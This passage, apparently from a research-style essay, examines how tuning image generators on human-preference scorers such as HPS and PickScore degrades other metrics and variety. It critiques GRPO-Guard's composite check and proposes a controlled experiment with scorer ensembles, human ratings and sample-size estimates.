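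| Measure | Untuned | Tuned on HPS |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 |
| CLIPScore | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 |
| Aesthetic predictor (a newer version) | 6.417 | 5.888 |

A developer who checked only PickScore, ImageReward and Q-Align would have concluded that the tuning was harmless. CLIPScore and GenEval, which don't measure preference, showed a serious problem, and so did the aesthetic predictor. None of these six metrics directly measures variety.

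A composite score can have the same weakness. *GRPO-Guard*, a method for limiting overoptimization, tracks a "gold" score made from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. This is a reasonable check when the training reward is GenEval or text accuracy, which don't measure image quality as the gold scorers do. When the training reward is PickScore, the gold score comes from other models of human preference, so it could rise because of a bias it shares with PickScore.

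*GRPO-Guard* also includes a study in which people compared 100 pairs of images, but only for the GenEval and text tasks. The PickScore run, where the gold score is least independent, had no such check. In any case, people who see one pair at a time can't notice that a generator keeps producing similar images.

### A sounder test

A better experiment would train the same generator, with the same algorithm and prompts, on rewards that differ only in how much their scorers have in common. Four versions would cover the main possibilities.

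| Training reward | What it would test |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 alone | How much variety one scorer costs |
| Three retrained copies of HPSv2.1 | Whether removing random errors helps |
| HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS | Whether near-duplicates with different data help |
| HPSv2.1, an object detector and a defect scorer | Whether dissimilar scorers help |

Before training, researchers should have people rate a sample of the untuned generator's images and then calculate how strongly the scorers' errors correlate. Repeating this on images from the tuned generators would show whether the correlation rises during training. No published study seems to have measured this for image scorers.

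Researchers also need to compare the versions at equal image quality, because an ensemble that merely slows training will look more diverse after the same number of steps, as the DanceGRPO results illustrate. They can't use reward to match quality because each version has a different reward. Instead, they could save many checkpoints from each run, have people rate the quality of the images, and plot variety against that rating. An ensemble would have a real advantage only if its images were more varied than those of equal quality from a single-scorer run stopped early.

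To measure variety, raters should see sets of perhaps nine images and answer separate questions about how good the images are and how much they differ. Half the sets could come from one open-ended prompt and half from prompts that name different styles or people, since a generator can pass one test and fail the other. Automatic measures would also help if training didn't use their features. The raters should come from outside the groups that supplied the preference data, and a vision-language model could be another judge if none of the scorers is derived from it.

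Such a study would need more comparisons than most papers collect. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference, the study would need about 780 independent comparisons. It would also need several training runs for each reward to separate that reward's effect from chance.

If the dissimilar scorers preserved more variety than the near-duplicates at the same quality, shared preferences would be an important cause of the uniform look. If all four versions lost about the same amount of variety, the more likely cause would be maximizing any single score, and better scorers wouldn't fix that. Because the retrained copies have the same preferences, they could preserve variety only by removing random errors.
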